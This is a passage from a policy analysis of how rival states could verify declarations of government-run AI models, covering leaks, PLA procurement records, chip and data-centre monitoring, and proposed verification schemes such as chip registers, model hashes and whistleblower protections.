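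Suppliers have many employees, but those employees may also know little about how the government uses their systems. A researcher at Google DeepMind told the reporter that colleagues could not see or verify how the military would use systems they had helped to build. Anthropic was in the same position with Claude Gov. These employees can reveal that a contract exists and perhaps what it permits. If the department ran an eleventh model and left it out of its declaration, they might know that they had delivered the model, but they would have no way of knowing whether it had been declared.

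The Pentagon also wants more control over the hardware. Harper reports that the Pentagon has asked Congress to fund secure, government-owned data centres because it cannot train models on classified data in commercial ones. Contractors would still operate them, so the number of people who know about the work would fall only somewhat.

### Leaks from Chinese and Russian contractors

China and Russia also rely on private contractors, whose files have leaked. In February 2024 an unknown person posted more than 500 files from i-Soon, a Shanghai hacking company, on the code-sharing site GitHub. The files included contracts, product manuals and chat logs in which employees complained about their pay. They showed that i-Soon sold its services to China's police, intelligence ministry and armed forces, and had broken into the networks of several foreign governments. Two employees told the Associated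 Press that the company and the police were investigating the leak. In March 2025 the US Justice Department charged eight i-Soon employees and two Chinese police officers over hacking that went back to about 2016.

The Geedge Networks leak of September 2025 was far larger, at more than 100,000 documents. Geedge makes equipment for censoring and monitoring internet traffic, and one of its founders is Fang Binxing, often called the father of China's Great Firewall. Journalists and human rights groups used the files to show that the company had supplied Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar, as well as some Chinese provinces. Outsiders had known about the Great Firewall for decades, but the leak let them read engineers' notes on how a version of it worked.

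Neither leak contains much about AI or describes a military AI model. A third leak is more relevant. In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University described nearly 400 pages of documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company. According to the documents, GoLaxy used AI to run propaganda campaigns and had compiled profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress. GoLaxy denied this. If the documents are accurate, a Chinese declaration of government AI should have included GoLaxy's system, or at least the agency paying for it.

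The best-known Russian example, the Vulkan files, concerns military cyber warfare rather than AI. Shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, someone angry about the war gave a German reporter thousands of pages from NTC Vulkan, a Moscow software company. An international group of news outlets published the story in March 2023. Vulkan had worked for Russian military and security agencies on tools to find weak points in foreign networks and on a system to control what people in a region could see online. Reporters could not establish whether anyone had used the tools in a real attack.

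Another set of Russian files that mentions AI was stolen by outsiders. In November 2022 the Cyber Partisans, a group of Belarusian dissidents, announced that they had hacked a branch of Roskomnadzor, Russia's media regulator. Journalists found plans in the files for Oculus, a system that uses neural networks to look for banned material in images and videos. The regulator confirmed in February 2023 that it had launched Oculus, so a closed state's internal AI became known at about the time it went into service.

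### Do democracies leak more?

Democracies and autocracies both leak, but democracies appear to leak sooner and to leak about military AI.

| What became known | Who disclosed it | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| Google's work on Maven | Google employees | 6 months after Google won the contract |
| Lavender | Intelligence officers | 6 months after the war began |
| Limits on military use of Claude | The company, officials and court filings | 2 years after military use began |
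| i-Soon's hacking | Unknown | 8 years after the earliest hacking in the US charges |
| Geedge's censorship equipment | Unknown | 7 years after the company's founding |
| Vulkan's cyber tools | Anonymous source | 7 years after the earliest document |

The gap looks large, but the times are measured from different starting points. Maven's is counted from a contract and Geedge's from the founding of the company, whose newest products were much less than seven years old when the files appeared. Oculus would be an exception on the authoritarian side. On the democratic side, the secret American biodefence projects that reporters uncovered in 2001 had lasted about four years. These are also famous cases, not a random sample.

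Democratic and authoritarian states differ more clearly in what happens after a leak. An Israeli spokesman had to explain Lavender on the record, and an American judge could read Michael's emails, but no Chinese court has made a ministry produce its correspondence with i-Soon. The rival does not strictly need any of that, since any intelligence service could download the i-Soon files from a public website. But official replies and court records help outsiders judge whether a leak is genuine and complete, and a leak from a closed state usually comes without them.

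None of the files from closed states described a model that an army uses to choose targets or break codes. That could be because the most sensitive work happens inside military institutes, where fewer people know about it and security is better. Intelligence agencies could also have such files and be keeping them secret.

### Penalties and protected channels

Open states also punish leakers. Under the US Espionage Act, disclosing national defence information without permission carries up to ten years in prison per offence. Daniel Hale, a former Air Force intelligence analyst, was sentenced to 45 months in 2021 for giving a reporter documents about drone strikes. Israel imprisoned the technician Mordechai Vanunu for 18 years for revealing details of its nuclear weapons program to a British newspaper in 1986.

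The penalties in closed states can be harsher. China announced in 2016 that it had sentenced Huang Yu, a former technician at a cryptography research institute, to death for selling secrets to a foreign power. Russia raised the maximum sentence for treason to life in 2023. Selling secrets to a foreign government differs from talking to a newspaper, so the sentences are not directly comparable. But a Chinese engineer who wanted to expose a false declaration would have no independent newspaper at home to approach, and a prosecutor could see going to a foreign one as close to espionage.

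American law gives people in classified work a protected way to report concerns to cleared overseers. Under a 1998 law, an intelligence employee or contractor can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees. Later rules forbid retaliation, including revoking a security clearance. These protections do not cover a person who gives classified information to a reporter.

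The term "urgent concern" covers serious violations of law and false statements to Congress. Whether an undeclared AI model would qualify depends partly on the form of the agreement. If a treaty required the government to declare its models, an employee who knew of an undeclared one would have a fairly strong case. If the declaration were a voluntary confidence-building measure, leaving a model out might break no law, and the employee would have to argue that it was some other kind of serious abuse.

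A complaint made through the protected route can still become public. In August 2019 an intelligence employee used it to complain about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The acting director of national intelligence withheld the complaint from the congressional intelligence committees, but Michael Atkinson, then the intelligence community's inspector general, told them it existed. A declassified version was released about six weeks after the employee filed it. Trump dismissed Atkinson in April 2020. A complaint about a missing AI model would have less political appeal, and most of its details would probably stay classified.

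### The Pentagon's press rules

In October 2025 the Pentagon tried to limit disclosure through journalists. To keep their building passes, reporters had to accept that officials could treat them as a security risk and revoke the passes if they sought information the department had not authorised for release, even if it was unclassified. Almost every large news organisation, including Fox News, refused, and their reporters handed in their passes.

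The New York Times sued in December. In March 2026 Judge Paul Friedman ruled that central parts of the policy violated the Constitution, and the Pentagon said it would appeal. It also closed the area where reporters had worked inside the building and announced that journalists would need escorts, so reporters did not regain the access they had before.

The Pentagon's restrictions on reporters' access do not seem to have stopped disclosures about military AI. Reporters covered the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in January and February 2026, citing people familiar with the matter, and Google's classified deal leaked that spring. Several of the people who knew about these contracts worked in California and did not need to meet reporters at the Pentagon. The restrictions could matter more for systems that the military develops itself, because fewer outsiders know about them. It is hard to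 say how many stories about military AI the restrictions have prevented.

### What known leaks cannot show

Outsiders can infer very little about how many secret AI programs a country has from the number that leak. Suppose journalists have exposed five in some country. If each program had a 50% chance of leaking, the country probably had about ten, and five are still hidden. If the chance was 5%, it probably had about 100, and 95 are still hidden. A closed state with few leaks could therefore be running a handful of programs or hiding hundreds.

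Leaks are also a biased sample, because people take risks to disclose things that trouble them and editors print stories that readers care about. If a government had 20 controversial AI programs, each with a 50% chance of leaking, and 200 dull ones, each with a 2% chance, on average ten controversial programs and four dull ones would leak. The controversial programs would make up about 70% of the leaks but only 9% of all the programs. Maven, Lavender and the clauses in Anthropic's contract all raised questions about killing or surveillance. Almost nobody would risk prison to reveal a model that plans fuel deliveries, even though leaving it out of a declaration would be just as much of an omission.

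The worst case for a rival is a very important program that upsets nobody who works on it. A model that breaks foreign codes might be one. Its developers may well be proud of it, and in a democracy they may think the public would approve.

People with clearances could estimate the leak rate better than outsiders. GAO's auditors have seen the Pentagon's classified list of more than 200 AI-related activities and could count how many had appeared in unauthorised press reports. That would give a rough leak rate for one open state, but only for activities the department had listed.

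## What outsiders can learn about AI in closed states

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) advertises openly for some of the AI it wants to buy. In 2023 and 2024 it published thousands of requests for software to recognise targets, find submarines and make deepfakes, often with detailed technical requirements. Outsiders can therefore learn a good deal about what the PLA wants and who sells to it. It is much harder to find out whether the systems were delivered, whether they work and whether anyone uses them, which a rival would need to know to check a declaration.

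### Who sells AI to the PLA

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, has studied the PLA's procurement documents in several reports. One of them, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), analysed 2,857 AI-related award notices from January 2023 to December 2024. An award notice names the winner of a contract and usually gives the price.

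The researchers found the notices by searching for Chinese keywords. They classified each notice twice, first by checking its title against more keyword lists and then by using an OpenAI language model to check whether the notice met a written definition. If the two results differed, a person decided. The researchers used the same model to extract the winners, bids and prices, and checked a sample by hand.

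The broad definition of "AI-related" covers drones, specialised chips and data labelling as well as AI software, but leaves out medical systems. Keywords such as "server", "software" and "data" counted in favour of including a notice. The 2,857 notices therefore do not represent 2,857 AI systems, and a declaration that listed only models would cover only a fraction of them.

The contracts went to 1,560 organisations. McFaul and colleagues used company websites and business registrations to examine the 338 that had won at least two, and credited subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organisations. They sorted these organisations into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", meaning firms that do not describe themselves as state-owned. The 243 nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, more than either other group. But the two largest winners were the Chinese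 Academy of Sciences, whose institutes won 92 contracts, and CETC, a state-owned electronics group that won 90. The average contract for a state-owned enterprise was worth about $747,000, compared with $170,000 for a nontraditional vendor.

PLA buying also seems to be growing. The number of notices rose from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. The study reports this as a 16% increase, but its counts give 20%. The study makes no firm claim about the whole two years because some contracts from January to April 2023 are missing.

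The study's main limitation is that it does not include classified contracts. It therefore almost certainly understates what the PLA buys, and the public contracts may not be typical of the rest. The 2,090 notices with a listed price totaled $535.5 million over two years. China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its military, so these contracts amount to roughly 0.1% of its military spending.

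### What the PLA asks for

Award notices identify sellers but give little detail about the products, so Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, studied more than 9,000 requests for proposals from the same two years. They found these with the same filter, translated them with a language model, and read a large subset themselves, checking the original Chinese. Their report focuses on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting.

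Some of the requests are remarkably specific:

- One PLA buyer wanted a deepfake system with a library of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages, able to replace the faces of people in videos.
- Another wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away.
- Several wanted AI to pick out submarines from sonar data, and others wanted algorithms to work out a satellite's orbit.
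- A request for tools to test encryption mentioned what was probably MISTY1, a standard that the Japanese government used until 2013. Probasco and colleagues suggest that the PLA may want to read old intercepted messages.

The PLA probably publishes such details because it wants commercial firms to bid, including firms that have never worked with the military. A closed state that keeps its requirements secret may have to rely on the defence conglomerates it already knows.

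Most of the requests had small budgets, many had deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues think many were experiments that the PLA did not necessarily expect to succeed. They did not count requests by type of AI or military task because many were too vague or covered several tasks. The report therefore shows the range of Chinese interests better than their relative importance.

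The 9,000 requests and 2,857 awards do not show what share of projects went ahead. One project can produce several requests, starting with a notice that the PLA intends to buy something, and some awards are missing or classified.

Other researchers also cannot easily check the findings. The requests are no longer accessible online, and Probasco and colleagues left out references to individual documents because of their sensitivity, though they invite readers to contact them. A government that wanted to accuse China of a false declaration would need its own copies of the requests.

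### DeepSeek in military tenders

The most useful documents for a declaration of models are those that name a model. The name that appears most often is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download many of its models. Reuters reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records, and its report in the Taipei Times (2025) mentions a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek and one that referred to Alibaba's Qwen. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, also from October 2025, counted "dozens" of documents over six months. A US State Department official gave a figure of more than 150, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2025), but that count included buyers outside the PLA.

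The counts differ partly because they cover different buyers and periods, and Reuters could not verify all the tenders that Jamestown had seen. All the counts are small compared with the roughly 25,000 notices that Jamestown says the PLA's procurement platform posts every day. But even the lowest count would make it hard for China to file a credible declaration that left DeepSeek out.

More recent tenders name other models. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes records that two committees of the US House of Representatives collected. In October 2024 a military buyer wanted GLM, a family of models from the company Zhipu, on an office network. In January 2026 another wanted servers for a command system that could run both Qwen and DeepSeek. In May, the PLA asked for comments on a project to run DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models on an internal network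 with no internet connection. An entry in a declaration might look much like that. However, the committees did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

Chinese military researchers also publish criticism of the models. According to Jamestown, experts at the PLA's artillery and air defence academy warned that DeepSeek's R1 model was too large for small drones, while the smaller V3 sometimes made unstable or high-risk decisions, such as assigning targets too aggressively. GAO's auditors published nothing comparable about Maven. But the Chinese researchers were writing about models in general, so their criticism does not show how any deployed system performs.

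Published research can also show how Chinese military AI was developed. Baptista (2026) reported in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* that researchers in China had used OpenAI and Anthropic models to train AI for defence. Reuters separately found 35 patent applications in which academics at military-linked universities referred to Nvidia's A100 chips, and 15 that cited Huawei's Ascend chips, though a patent application doesn't prove that anyone built the product.

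### A request for sixteen chips

Outsiders can infer a lot about a military AI project from a single tender. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) describes a May 2025 tender from a PLA research laboratory for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which the United States does not allow companies to export to China. The laboratory wanted the chips to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics with two language models, DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B, probably to study how objects appear to radar and heat sensors.

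The request is good evidence of intent. The laboratory had chosen its models and still preferred American chips more than two years after the US government restricted them. It presumably thought a supplier could get them.

The number of chips is also evidence of what the laboratory planned to do. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, which is plenty for running both models and adapting them to the laboratory's own data. But DeepSeek used 2,048 chips of the same generation to train V3, so the laboratory was almost certainly not planning to train a leading model from scratch.

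The evidence ends there, and McFaul and Bresnick do not report whether a supplier won the contract or delivered the chips. The laboratory may have received the chips but used them for something else. It could also have downloaded the models without receiving the chips and run them on Chinese hardware. A language model may have been little help with radar and infrared physics. Even a successful project might have produced only a research paper and had no effect on any aircraft or missile.

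If China then filed a declaration that omitted both models, the United States could ask about the tender, and China could reply that the laboratory had cancelled the purchase. The public description of the tender would not disprove this. American officials would still learn from the tender which laboratory to ask about, and inspectors would know where to go if the agreement allowed inspections.

Outsiders can struggle even to count the projects. In March 2025 a military unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber range, a network on which people practise attacks and defence, that could work with DeepSeek on "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". IANS describes a military notice dated 10 July that uses the same two phrases. The notice could be for a second cyber range, a later stage of the first, or another attempt to buy something the PLA had failed to get.

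### What the notices miss

Outsiders learn least from procurement records about the programs a state most wants to hide. A classified purchase leaves no public notice, and a model that a military institute trains with its own staff and chips may need no outside purchase. The chance of detection therefore varies a great deal between models, and a government that intends to cheat can choose which to hide. If a state had nine commercial models that each had a 50% chance of coming to light and one military model with a 2% chance, the average would be about 45%. But a government that wanted to hide one model would pick the military one, so its rival should plan on a 2% chance of detecting it.

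Published audits in open states would also be unlikely to reveal a model that an intelligence agency had built for itself.

The gap may be smaller for the most powerful models. McFaul and Bresnick believe China's leading commercial laboratories, not the government, develop the country's most capable AI. If so, outsiders can study many of the models the PLA would want, because the developers publish their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology identified a Zhipu model as the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber operations. American officials could test such a model without espionage.

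Outsiders would still not know what the PLA had done to its own copy of a model such as Qwen. The committee points out that a user can download a model, adapt it and rename it, and it found that American companies' use of Chinese models was hard to track. A PLA unit could train a copy of Qwen on secret data and declare it only as "Qwen". Beijing has also reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, which would make them harder for outsiders to study.

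Evidence of actual use in China comes mostly from what the government chooses to show. State media have published images of armed robot dogs from the company Unitree in military drills. In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled a vehicle powered by DeepSeek that could carry out support missions by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Reuters found a November 2024 tender for robot dogs that would scout in groups and clear explosives, but could not tell whether anyone had fulfilled it.

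Foreign governments know more than the public does. The House committees received classified briefings and attached a classified annex to their report. They also disclosed that people associated with a PLA cyber unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. From these visits the committees concluded, with moderate confidence, that Zhipu and the unit had a line of contact, but they did not say what the visitors had discussed. Washington therefore knows at least what public research has established about Chinese military AI.

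### Closed databases and false notices

China has made this kind of research harder. In April 2023 CNKI, its main academic database, suspended foreign institutions' access to some material, including dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. Foreign users also lost access to parts of several Chinese corporate databases. A revised counter-espionage law took effect that July and extended the definition of spying to cover documents and data related to national security, which made collecting such material inside China riskier.

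The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2023 that American think tank studies based on open sources, including some by CSET, had helped prompt the restrictions. If that is right, publishing a finding can make the next one harder to get. An open government using such research to check a declaration would then have a reason to keep its best sources secret, but this would also leave its own legislators and public with less evidence.

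The restrictions are far from complete. McFaul and colleagues still collected registration data on the companies they studied, and Jamestown cited Chinese military conference papers from 2025. Probasco and colleagues do not explain why the procurement requests went offline. Officials may have removed them because foreigners were reading them, or because the deadlines had passed.

China could also publish false notices to mislead foreigners. None of the procurement studies identifies one, but the PLA has a record of exaggeration. According to DefenseScoop (2025), a Pentagon report said China used accounts posing as Taiwanese citizens during exercises in 2024 to make its forces look stronger than they were. Most tenders are probably genuine, because inventing thousands of them would take a lot of work and waste real bidders' time. But China could easily plant ten, which might be enough to send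 American analysts after programs that did not exist.

Ordinary exaggeration is probably a more common problem. Chinese leaders want the military to adopt AI quickly, so an officer has a reason to describe a conventional database as intelligent. Universities and companies also have a reason to exaggerate, because they want funding. Reuters could not verify a claim by researchers at Xi'an Technological University that their DeepSeek system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours.

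Some records may also be misleading because of fraud that isn't aimed at foreigners. Xinhua's *Across China* (2026) reports that an AI system for checking public bids in Hefei had helped the authorities solve 324 cases of collusion. In one sewer project, two supposedly separate bids shared 456 passages and 44 typing errors. These were civilian contracts, but if military bidders colluded in the same way, some losing bids could have been submitted for show, and the similar success rates of private and state-owned bidders might not be the sign of competition that the CSET study took them to be.

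### The algorithm registry

China also has a public registry of algorithms, but its rules are aimed at companies rather than at government AI. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion have had to register them with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Later rules extended the requirement to tools for making synthetic media and to generative AI services such as chatbots. By the end of March 2025, 346 generative AI services had registered.

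Companies have to give the regulator information about how their systems work and an assessment of their security. The public sees much less. The regulator's first published list, from August 2022, named 30 algorithms and their owners and briefly described what each algorithm was for.

China's AI registry gives the government information about companies, but outsiders learn little from it about the government's own AI programs. The rules for generative AI apply to services offered to the public, so a model that runs only on a military network does not have to be registered. A foreign analyst can use the registry to identify commercial models that a Chinese agency might buy, but not to find out which agencies have bought them.

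The American inventories of AI uses cover government agencies, not companies. The Pentagon is exempt, so neither country has a public list of military models.

### Russia

Russia publishes less than China about what its military buys. Since 2017 the government has moved much of its defence purchasing into closed procedures, partly to protect suppliers from Western sanctions, and it stopped publishing detailed spending data after invading Ukraine in 2022. No known public dataset of Russian military AI contracts is as large as CSET's datasets of Chinese contracts.

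Outsiders can learn something about how these programs are organised from official announcements. In 2022, for example, the Russian Defence Ministry said it had created a department to develop AI. Researchers also use state media, arms fairs, technical journals and the leaked contractor files. Arms makers have a reason to exaggerate at a fair, and a prototype shown there may never enter service.

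Russian weapons that fall on Ukrainian territory provide another kind of evidence. Ukrainian specialists found Nvidia computing modules in Lancet attack drones. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency published an analysis of another drone, the V2U, which it said used AI to find and choose targets by itself. The drone carried a small Chinese-made computer with an Nvidia module.

Unlike Chinese tenders, wreckage proves that somebody built and used the hardware. It can also contain software. But Ukraine is at war with Russia and has its own reasons to publicise Russian use of foreign parts. An onboard computer also does not prove that the drone chose its target without human help, and wreckage reveals nothing about models that stay on a server in Moscow. American analysts have no comparable debris from China, which has not fought a major war since 1979.

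### Satellites, chips and power

Analysts can use satellite images to find large data centres, even during construction, and to estimate how many chips a site could support from its buildings, cooling equipment and power connections. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported on plans for about three dozen data centres in the deserts of western China that would use more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in total. Its reporters relied on official approvals, tender documents and company filings, and visited one of the areas. They could confirm that construction was under way, but not that the developers had the chips.

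Power use also reveals large sites more readily than small ones. Sixteen H100s fit into two servers that draw about 20 kilowatts at most, whereas a large data centre might draw 100 megawatts, or 5,000 times as much. A satellite that can detect the data centre cannot detect two servers in an ordinary laboratory. These methods are therefore better at detecting where somebody might train a very large model than where a military unit runs one.

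Satellite images do not show who is using the computers, even at a large site. The PLA can rent capacity from a commercial supplier, and its work there would look the same as commercial AI training. McFaul and Bresnick describe a July 2024 request for 10 million hours of supercomputer processing time from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips.

AI chip sales could help set an upper limit on a country's computing power if the figures were reliable. CSET warned in *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report, that large-scale smuggling was undermining American export controls. The Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026) describes both legal and illegal purchases. An Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that the company could not track individual resales of its products. Foreign sales also omit the chips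 China makes itself and do not show the military's share. Monitoring chips and data centres under an agreement could provide better information.

### The same methods applied to the United States

To judge how opaque China is, it would be fairer to ask what a Chinese research group would find if it used CSET's methods on the Pentagon than to compare Chinese tenders with American leaks and audits.

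A group studying American military AI in the same way would have an easier start. Anyone can search US government websites for contract requests and awards, although the Pentagon's award records appear after a 90-day delay and classified contracts never appear. The group would find requests much like the Chinese ones. In a note on maritime targeting, Probasco and colleagues cite a US Navy solicitation from April 2025 for an AI agent that would combine and interpret data. The Intercept reported in October 2024 that American special operations forces wanted technology to create convincing fake internet users, which is similar to the PLA's deepfake library.

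Chinese researchers studying American contracts would probably find larger ones. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the limit on a single Palantir contract for Maven by $795 million, well above the $535.5 million total for all the priced awards in CSET's Chinese dataset. The Pentagon may not spend up to the limit, but the comparison suggests that China's biggest AI purchases are either undisclosed or included in larger weapons contracts.

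They would then run into the same problem as CSET, because contract records do not show whether a system works or how the military uses it. They would also have more trouble studying American models than outsiders have studying the closed state's, because most of the leading American companies on classified networks keep the weights of their best models private. A Chinese laboratory can send questions to the commercial versions but cannot inspect their internals.

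| Evidence | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase records | Thousands of public notices, many now offline | Searchable databases, with a delay for military awards |
| Names of models or suppliers | Some tenders name specific models | Announcements usually name companies |
| Weights of leading models | Often public | Mostly private |
| Audits of military AI | No known public reports | Public reports on management, with many findings classified |
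| Military use | Occasional images and claims in state media | User numbers, official statements, press reports and court records |

In May 2026, both countries' plans for closed military networks became visible in similar detail. The PLA named four families of models it wanted, and the Pentagon named the companies that would supply its classified networks. But the PLA was only asking for comments, while the American companies had already signed.

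The difference in transparency grows after a military buys an AI system. Chinese analysts can find published figures for how many users Maven has and how many targets it has helped the American military strike. American analysts studying the PLA command system that uses Qwen and DeepSeek can find a request for servers, but no public count of its users or official account of what it has done.

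## What designs for AI verification can equalise

Designs for verifying AI agreements would use cooperative monitoring to learn what outside research cannot, such as which models a closed military network runs today. A government would declare its chips or models, and inspectors and instruments would check the declaration. Hardware checks could work almost as well in China as in the United States. But they are best at finding large computing projects, and many models governments run for themselves are small. Interviews and whistleblowing can reveal small projects and need less preparation, but they work worst in a closed state.

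Four works set out such designs, mostly to limit powerful AI rather than to list the AI that governments run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six "layers" of verification, each meant to detect violations without the others. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examine how governments could locate AI chips, rule out large secret training runs and test each other's models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a ban on training the most powerful AI.

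*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), the newest paper on the subject, is by Chinese and Western researchers. It distinguishes three kinds of verification. Roughly, oversight-based verification relies on people and institutions, proof-based verification on technical proof of a claim, and infrastructure-based verification on control of the machines. The paper appeared six months after the Beijing summit that led to government talks on AI. Those talks are vulnerable to worries about access and verification, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

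### Four ways to cheat

Under the six-layer scheme, a government would declare which large AI computers it has and what it uses them for. It could then cheat in four ways:

- It could lie about what a declared computer did.
- It could truthfully report something that breaks the rules and hope nobody notices.
- It could run undeclared work on a declared computer.
- It could use a computer that it never declared.

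A sensible government would cheat in whichever of these ways is least likely to be caught, so verification is only about as strong as its weakest check. Suppose inspectors have a 90% chance of catching the first three kinds of cheating in either country, but their chance of finding an undeclared computer is 60% in the open state and 10% in the closed one. Both governments would hide a computer if they cheated at all, and the open state would be six times as likely to get caught, even though the other three checks work equally well in both countries.

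### Counting chips

The draft agreement would give each country 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list each cluster's location and the type, number and, where available, serial numbers of its chips. Governments would update it at least every 90 days, and inspectors would visit the sites and monitor transfers.

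Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres. Data centres are fairly easy to hide, and it is increasingly possible to train a model across several small ones. The chips come from a few companies. According to the draft agreement, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, though China has its own growing supply chain.

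For new chips, this method depends little on how open a society is. An inspector can count chips in a Chinese server as easily as in an American one, and nobody has to volunteer information. Existing chips are a bigger problem, because there are millions of them and inspectors would have to find them first. The draft's notes suggest that intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with around 10,000 H100s, but that it is uncertain whether they could locate sites with 1,000, and that sites with fewer than 100 would likely be difficult to find.

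Under the draft, each government would search its own territory for the smaller sites, using sales records, the police and interviews with technicians. Foreign inspectors would oversee the search, but according to the notes, this might not be enough if a government deliberately undermined it. A journalist or former contractor might expose the sabotage in an open state, but this would be less likely in a closed one. The difference in openness therefore still matters for these searches, where cheating is easiest.

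### Watching what the chips do

A register shows that a government has a computer but not what it runs. One way to find out is to attach network taps, which would record a sample of the data passing between chips, and other sensors to measure power use or temperature. A verifier could also rerun random parts of the declared work to see whether the results match. It would then estimate how much computing all the declared work needed and compare that with what the sensors recorded. If the chips had done much more, the government would have to explain the difference.

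The estimate would never be exact. With a hypothetical 5% margin of error, a cluster of 10,000 chips could do 500 chips' worth of secret work without raising suspicion. That is more than thirty times the size of the largest cluster the draft agreement would leave unregistered.

Security features inside the chips could be more precise. A chip that starts up only with approved software could keep a signed record of everything it runs. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* expects current versions to be hackable. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in such features in its own and AMD's products. Washington would also be reluctant to trust a chip designed by Huawei, and Beijing would have similar doubts about Nvidia's. Replacing 4 million H100s with more secure chips would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each.

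Rerunning a military's work would expose its secrets unless both sides could trust the computer that did it. One proposal is a small "trusted cluster" that both governments guard. The verifier supplies the computers and protects them from tampering so that it can trust the test results. The government under inspection controls the surrounding room, where it can block radio signals, search people as they leave, and limit what gets out to a short answer such as "pass" or "fail". Confidential Computing, a feature of some AI chips, is meant to provide the same protection with encryption.

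A similar proof could help verify a government's list of models. A hash is a short code calculated from a model's files, and it changes if anyone alters the model. Scher and Thiergart propose comparing hashes to confirm that the model under test is the one in use. A government that declared ten models could hand over ten hashes, and monitored computers could confirm that they had run nothing else. The rival would not learn what any of the models did. A PLA unit that had trained a copy of Qwen on secret data could no longer declare it simply as "Qwen", because the hash would be different.

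Technical checks on hardware would expose an undeclared AI model only if it ran on a monitored computer. But these checks don't need a free press or independent courts, so they can reduce the difference in transparency between open and closed states.

The reduction depends on getting equipment and inspectors into the building. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often replace technology that is not ready yet. But closed states usually have more to lose from giving access, because of the transparency–security trade-off. Making hardware checks work in the next few years would therefore require more of the access that closed states resist most.

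### Interviews, whistleblowers and spies

The other layers of the six-layer scheme rely on how hard it is to keep a large group of people quiet. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. In a group that size, some people might reveal a violation by accident or contradict one another in interviews, and a whistleblower would report it deliberately.

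Secret police can watch an engineer's phone and computer, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes meetings in person. The government would regularly send relevant staff to a nearby building that the verifier controls. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so a long conversation would not give a whistleblower away. Staff could use a screen hidden from both sides' representatives to compare the government's declaration with what they knew about their own work. The two governments would agree in advance on which questions the verifier could ask.

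Under the draft agreement, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, but a researcher's own government could supervise, officially to prevent misconduct. A Chinese engineer is unlikely to mention an undeclared model while an official from Beijing is listening. Scher and Thiergart propose holding interviews on neutral ground with guarantees of safety, which seems more likely to get honest answers.

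Even private meetings would probably work less well in a closed state, where people who report a violation put themselves and their families at greater risk. Suppose 287 people know about a violation, and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in the open state but a 0.05% chance in the closed one. The chance of at least one report is about 94% in the open state and 13% in the closed state. If only 20 people know, the chances fall to 18% and 1%. The individual probabilities are invented, but whistleblower programs would work poorly in any state for detecting violations by a small team adapting a downloaded model on a classified network. Such teams may become more common as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

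The draft agreement includes protections meant to make whistleblowers more likely to come forward. Governments would have to offer them and their families asylum and safe travel documents. Public officials would have the same protection as company employees, and no government could prosecute them for a report made in good faith. China would find this hard to accept. So would the United States, because Congress would have to allow American officials to report secret programs to the treaty's technical body, which would share everything it received with both Washington and Beijing.

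States can still use spies and satellites when cooperation fails. Under the draft, the United States and China would each run their own verification effort, and neither would be allowed to obstruct satellites or other lawful monitoring. The draft would not compensate for secrecy inside a closed state's institutions, where recruiting a source is dangerous.

### How ready the methods are

Scher and Thiergart estimated the times in this table, assuming that governments make a serious effort. The other columns follow from how the methods work.

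| Method | Readiness | Open and closed states | Reach over government-run models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers | Under a year | Similar for new chips, unequal for hidden ones | Show computers, not models |
| On-site inspection | Usable now | Similar once inspectors are inside | Weak where access is restricted |
| Tamper-proof monitoring devices | 2–3 years for one design | Similar | Good for known computers |
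| Proof that two models are the same | 1–4 years | Similar | Monitored computers only |
| Interviews | Under a year | Worse in closed states | Any model that staff will discuss |
| Whistleblower programs | Under a year | Worse in closed states | Any model that staff will report |

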